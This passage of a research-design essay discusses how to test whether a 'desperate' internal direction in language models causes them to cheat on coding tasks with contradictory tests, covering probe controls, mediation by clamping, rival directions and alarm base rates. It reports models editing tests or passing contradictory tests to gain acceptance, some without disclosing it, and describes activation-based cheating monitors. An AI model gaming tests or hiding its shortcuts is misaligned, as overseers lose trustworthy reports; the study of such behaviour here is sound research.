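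*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) provides 20 short programming tasks suitable for such a study. Each has a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicts the specification. For example, one specification asks for a palindrome checker that ignores punctuation, but a test requires it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The instructions tell the model to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but they also make acceptance conditional on passing every test. A run counts as cheating if the model edits the tests or its final code passes the contradictory test, so nobody has to judge the model's intentions.

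The model under study must cheat sometimes but not always, because an intervention can't lower a cheating rate of zero and a deadline can't raise a rate of 100%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs, and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its runs, so none of the three meets this requirement. The researchers also need access to the model's internal activity.

It is uncertain whether a deadline would change behaviour on these tasks. In the three models that cheated in the main experiment, a history of failure and criticism raised cheating from 68% to 86%, but under a threat of shutdown the rate was 67%. Ozer and Nti tested time pressure only in hypothetical dilemmas. Stated choices are a poor substitute for actions, since GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in 200 dilemmas but cheated in 86% of the real tasks.

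The prompt that adds a deadline should change nothing else. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave a small Qwen model impossible programming tasks and follow-up messages in different emotional tones. The model used shortcut language in 55% of runs with a message labelled "pressure", compared with 15% with one labelled "urgency". But the pressure message also included the words "a narrow shortcut is acceptable", so this permission may explain the difference, as Usman recognises. The measure also counted "narrow shortcut" as shortcut language, so a run could count merely because the model repeated the message. Only 15% of the runs with the pressure message produced code that passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one.

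In the desperation study, the two versions of each prompt could differ in a single word, giving the model either two "minutes" or two "months" to pass the tests. Both versions would then have the same length and almost the same vocabulary. Testing several such wordings would show whether the result depends on one phrase.

Another possible explanation is that the deadline changes how the model interprets conflicting instructions. When Ozer and Nti told the models that the specification takes priority and that they should report any conflict, no model cheated in any of the 280 runs. Some models may therefore have seen the tests as the real instruction. Checking whether the model tells the user what it did helps to distinguish this interpretation from deception. Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict in 70 of the 83 runs where it cheated, while Gemini never did. The study should therefore count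 undisclosed cheating as a separate outcome.

### Checking the direction before using it

The researchers build the "desperate" direction from stories on some topics and test it on stories about others. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) shows that a probe, a classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activity, can score well by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify the part of speech of each word in ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kind of probe on a control task in which every distinct word had a random label. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

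| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The probes are almost equally accurate at the real task, but the neural network probe can memorise so much that its accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents.

To test a "desperate" direction, researchers could give each story topic a random label and use the same method to build a direction for that label. If this direction separates the labelled stories as well as the "desperate" direction separates desperate stories from others, the method may be picking up topics. On new topics, the random-label direction should do no better than chance, while a direction that captures desperation should still separate desperate stories from others.

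A control task can wrongly count against a method or in its favour. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that other tests had shown to be selective still scored 74.5% on the random labels. The researchers question the assumption that a model's activity cannot contain the information needed to learn such labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activity encodes the property. That inference is too strong for emotions, because a direction that measured urgency instead could also pass the control task.

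*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls for a wider range of evidence. It criticises researchers who turn numerical representations of text into measures of concepts such as novelty or bias without checking what else affects the numbers. It proposes reporting the checks on five "validity cards", which could be adapted to this study as follows.

| Card | What to report for the "desperate" reading |
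|---|---|
| Stability | Agreement between readings when the story writer, story prompt or software changes |
| Agreement with an independent measure | Correlation with people's ratings of how desperate a text is, and how well the raters agree with each other |
| Independence and added value | How well topic, length and style predict the reading, and how much the reading improves on them in predicting the human ratings |
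| Known groups | The gap between texts that experts agree are desperate and texts they agree are not |
| Prediction of outcomes | What the reading adds to a prediction of cheating, and whether it also predicts something it should not, such as how the model names its variables |

A study that supports a causal claim needs at least the stability and independence cards. Li, Yu and colleagues examined 17 influential papers that measure social concepts in text and found that none had fully shown that its measure was distinct from things like topic and style.

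They tried both cards on a score for gratitude in online comments. Eight versions of the score agreed well (0.85, where 1 is perfect). Length and style explained only 2% of the variance in the score, but topic features explained 78%. The 78% overstates the problem, because the topic features came from word counts and some words are how people express gratitude. The highest-scoring comments included "Thanks!!" and "Thank you!" Researchers studying desperation would have to decide beforehand which words express the emotion and which, such as "rent" or "deadline", merely accompany it.

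Another check is to compare only the directions with each other. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) computed emotion directions in a speech model. Directions for different high-arousal emotions were almost as similar to each other as directions for the same emotion computed from different speakers. Steering produced the labelled emotion only for the one emotion whose direction was distinct from the rest. In the desperation study, two "desperate" directions computed from separate sets of stories should be clearly more similar to each other than either is to the "urgent" or "afraid" direction.

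Researchers should check both the emotion directions and the behaviour before the main experiment. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered models with emotion directions while the models answered a German questionnaire that helps voters choose a party. Mistral 7B was the model whose emotion directions passed the diagnostic and whose answers varied enough to test. Qwen 2.5 7B was stuck on one answer for 89% of the statements and Gemma 2 9B for 95%, so even a valid direction could have had little visible effect on them.

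In Mistral, pleasant emotions moved answers on individual policies to the left and unpleasant ones moved them to the right. The ranking of parties did not change in any of the 84 steered conditions. Hollbeck and colleagues also built a direction that contrasts duty-based with consequence-based moral reasoning. In Mistral it changed answers to moral questions as predicted but had no effect on the political tests. That null result is informative because the direction had already been shown to work on moral questions. In Gemma the direction had no effect even on the moral questions, so a null result on the political tests would have been weak evidence.

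### Predicting cheating on new tasks

For the second claim, researchers take the reading at a fixed point before the model cheats. For example, after the contradictory test fails, they can use the last token before the model's next edit. They then measure how well the reading predicts cheating on tasks they did not use to choose the direction, layer or threshold.

The stage of the run is a likely confound, since both the reading and the chance of cheating may rise with each failed attempt. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem. Its probes predict whether activity copied from a given point in a model's reasoning will recover the right answer, which happens more often at earlier points. The researchers also trained control probes on success and failure labels shuffled among states at the same point. On a measure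 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone does not explain their accuracy. In the cheating study, researchers could shuffle the outcomes among runs with the same number of failed attempts, but they would still need to control for length.

The sample size is the number of different prompts, not the number of runs. Usman's 20 runs per message came from four tasks with five runs each, and runs on the same task tend to turn out alike. If m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between tasks, then

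effective sample size = number of runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.5, Usman's 20 runs would provide about as much information as seven independent runs. Running the same four tasks thousands of times would never raise the equivalent number of independent runs above eight. Researchers comparing calm and pressured prompts should therefore calculate one difference for each task and treat those differences as the sample.

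### Changing the reading by a realistic amount

To support the third claim, researchers need to steer the model by as much as the deadline shifts its "desperate" reading. If the deadline raises that reading by 0.8 standard deviations, they should add 0.8 standard deviations to runs with the calm prompt. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) formally requires a substitute treatment to have the same effect on the outcome as the treatment it replaces. Here, steering is the substitute for desperation that arises from a prompt. Steering ten times as strongly would replace it with something that may never happen in ordinary use.

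Large pushes can also disrupt the model's output more for some emotions than for others. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy left the text fluent, while steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity. The cheating study should therefore include ordinary tasks with no contradictory test. If steering also makes the model fail those, a change in cheating may be due to general damage to the model's abilities.

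Repeating an experiment with different random seeds guards against lucky results. In *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026), researchers steered a model while it worked on a set of challenges. With one seed, adding "calm" raised the score by 6.4 percentage points. With ten seeds, the gain shrank to 2.1 points, and adding "desperate" raised the score by almost as much (2.0 points). Someone who ran only one seed might have concluded that calm in particular helps.

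### How much of the effect goes through desperation

The fourth claim is about mediation. Suppose the researchers obtain the following results, which are invented.

| Prompt | Change to the model's activity | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | None | 20% |
| Pressured | None | 50% |
| Pressured | "Desperate" clamped at its calm-prompt level | 41% |
| Pressured | Random directions clamped at their calm-prompt levels | 48% |
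| Calm | "Desperate" clamped at its pressured-prompt level | 24% |

Write C(prompt, desperation) for the cheating rate under one prompt when desperation has the level that the same or the other prompt normally produces. Then

total effect = C(pressured, pressured) − C(calm, calm) = 50 − 20 = 30 points

direct effect = C(pressured, calm) − C(calm, calm) = 41 − 20 = 21 points

indirect effect = C(pressured, pressured) − C(pressured, calm) = 50 − 41 = 9 points

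The direct effect is the deadline's effect while desperation stays at its calm level. The indirect effect is the part that disappears when researchers hold desperation at that level. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) explains that effects defined this way add up to the total effect. In this example, 9 of the 30 points, or 30%, depend on the reading.

Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) measures the indirect effect starting from the calm prompt instead. Researchers would keep that prompt and raise desperation to the level it reaches under the deadline, which here increases cheating by only 4 points. The other 5 points appear only when the model has both the deadline and the raised desperation. Both ways of measuring the effect are valid, but researchers should choose one as their main result before running the study.

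*Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) defines direct and indirect effects first for a single individual. In a study of emotion directions, the individual is a task, so researchers should clamp each task at the level its own calm version produces, not at an average across tasks. They should also match the stage of the run, because the reading just after a failed test may differ from the reading at the start.

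Clamping could change behaviour just by removing the reading's normal variation from token to token. To check, researchers can clamp the calm runs at their own calm level. If removing the variation has no effect, cheating should stay at 20%. The experiment that froze refusal words in Llama failed this kind of check, because freezing the scores at their normal values changed how often the model refused.

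In the example, clamping random directions removes 2 points, so 7 of the 9 points are specific to the "desperate" direction. But ordinary random directions are a weak comparison, because the deadline may hardly change the readings on them. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses random directions on which the variation in readings is within 20% of that on the direction under test. In the cheating study, the deadline should also change the readings on the random directions about as much as it changes those on the "desperate" direction.

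### Which rival directions to clamp next

The nine points still don't prove that the cause is an emotion, because clamping removes everything that the deadline changes along the "desperate" direction. If the direction also represents urgency, urgency may account for all nine. General unpleasantness and having few options left are other obvious alternative explanations.

Pressure to complete the task is a less obvious confound. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* builds one direction from moments when a Qwen model moved towards cheating and another from moments when it declined to, and the two have a cosine similarity of 0.35. Both kinds of moment tend to come late in the model's reasoning, and the researchers suggest that the shared part may represent this pressure. A deadline could plausibly raise it without causing any desperation.

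Researchers can compare the desperation direction with a rival direction by clamping each alone and then both together. The table gives two invented outcomes, showing the reduction in cheating in percentage points.

| Directions clamped | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" | 9 | 9 |
| "Urgent" | 10 | 3 |
| Both | 11 | 12 |
| Added by "desperate" when "urgent" is already clamped | 1 | 9 |

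In outcome A, clamping urgency produces nearly all of the effect that clamping desperation does, so the researchers should not attribute the effect to desperation. In outcome B, desperation keeps its whole effect, and the researchers can move on to the next rival explanation.

Desperation could still be relevant under outcome A, because what it shares with urgency may be an essential part of it. In the speech model, removing everything that the emotion directions shared left a direction with no steering effect, but keeping half of the shared part restored control over one of the emotions.

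The nine points could also be too low, because a model may represent the same thing along several directions. In Jiang's simplest example, a model's activity contains two copies of the same value. Removing the first copy disables the original probe, but a newly trained probe can still find the value in the second. In small models trained on tasks such as deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, Jiang removed the direction a probe had found, and a new probe was usually about as accurate as the original.

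Jiang then removed directions one at a time, aiming to continue until no linear probe beat chance. On two of the tasks, removing a single direction had reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the larger set eliminated between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, while removing random sets of the same size eliminated at most 4%. In one run of the remaining case, new probes were close to chance but the model still solved the task, so information can be present without being necessary.

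The desperation study should therefore include a new probe trained on the clamped activity. If that probe detects desperation as well as before, some of the 21 points in the direct effect may come from desperation. The researchers then could not conclude that desperation accounts for at most nine points, but this result would not support a claim that the nine points come from emotion.

### Decisions to make before seeing the results

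Researchers should choose the layers using pilot tasks that they leave out of the main experiment. Jiang takes the earliest layer whose accuracy is within half a percentage point of the highest. Researchers may need different layers for reading and for clamping. On a task about nested brackets, a probe was most accurate at layer 11 of Pythia-160M, but removing the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7.

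The same plan should fix the threshold for any alarm, the list of rivals, the size of each push and the smallest effect worth reporting. That smallest effect determines how many tasks the study needs. Suppose the change caused by clamping has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, with ten runs per task in each condition. Twenty tasks would give a 95% interval of about ±12 points, which is too wide to distinguish a nine-point effect from zero. With 200 tasks, the interval would be about ±3.5 points.

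A study should also report its null results. Ozer and Nti registered a test that combined their two kinds of pressure. The p-value was 0.046 before correcting for testing several hypotheses and 0.093 after, so they reported that the prediction was not supported. Their finding that repeated failure increased cheating came from a later analysis, which they labelled exploratory, so a new study would have to confirm it.

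### When prediction is enough

The full design is affordable for short tasks but impractical to repeat for every new version of a model, so a company that only wants an alarm may object to the cost. The design so far has eight conditions: the five in the table of invented results, the check on clamping, urgency alone, and urgency with desperation. With 200 tasks and ten runs of each task in each condition, that makes 16,000 runs. Ozer and Nti's 600 main runs cost $14.23, and at that rate 16,000 would cost about $380. But the longer programming sessions in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* took about three hours each on one high-end processor, so 16,000 would take 48,000 processor-hours. Steering and clamping also require researchers to run the model themselves.

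The objection is right about monitoring, which requires only the second claim, that the readings predict misbehaviour on new tasks. The same study of reward hacking shows that researchers can monitor cheating without referring to emotion. From 24 of their 103 recorded sessions, they built a direction that distinguishes moments when the model cheated from moments when it declined to. Readings along this direction were particularly volatile shortly before the model wrote about cheating or cheated. A "desperate" reading would be worth adding only if it predicted misbehaviour better than such a direction, or caught misbehaviour that nobody had labelled.

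A study of prediction also has to account for how often cheating occurs in real use. Suppose, as an invented example, that one session in 1,000 involves cheating, and that an alarm catches 80% of those sessions and goes off in 2% of honest ones. It would go off about 21 times per 1,000 sessions, and fewer than one of those alarms would be correct. A study in which half the runs involve cheating can therefore make an alarm look far more useful than it would be in practice.

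An alarm can also depend on a confound that later changes. Li, Yu and colleagues give the example of a classifier for toxic language that agrees with human labels partly because both wrongly flag African American dialect. Similarly, a "desperate" reading might predict cheating in programming sessions only because the model writes "doesn't work" more often as its attempts fail. The alarm could then miss a model that cheats on its first attempt. To detect this problem, researchers need to test the alarm on new kinds of task and check it regularly on real sessions, but they don't need clamping.

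Developers need causal evidence when they want to change a model in response to a reading. If desperation accompanies cheating without causing it, training the model to have lower "desperate" readings could remove a warning sign without reducing the cheating. Developers can sometimes fix the behaviour without knowing the mechanism, as Ozer and Nti did by clarifying the instructions, but they can do this only for conflicts they have foreseen.
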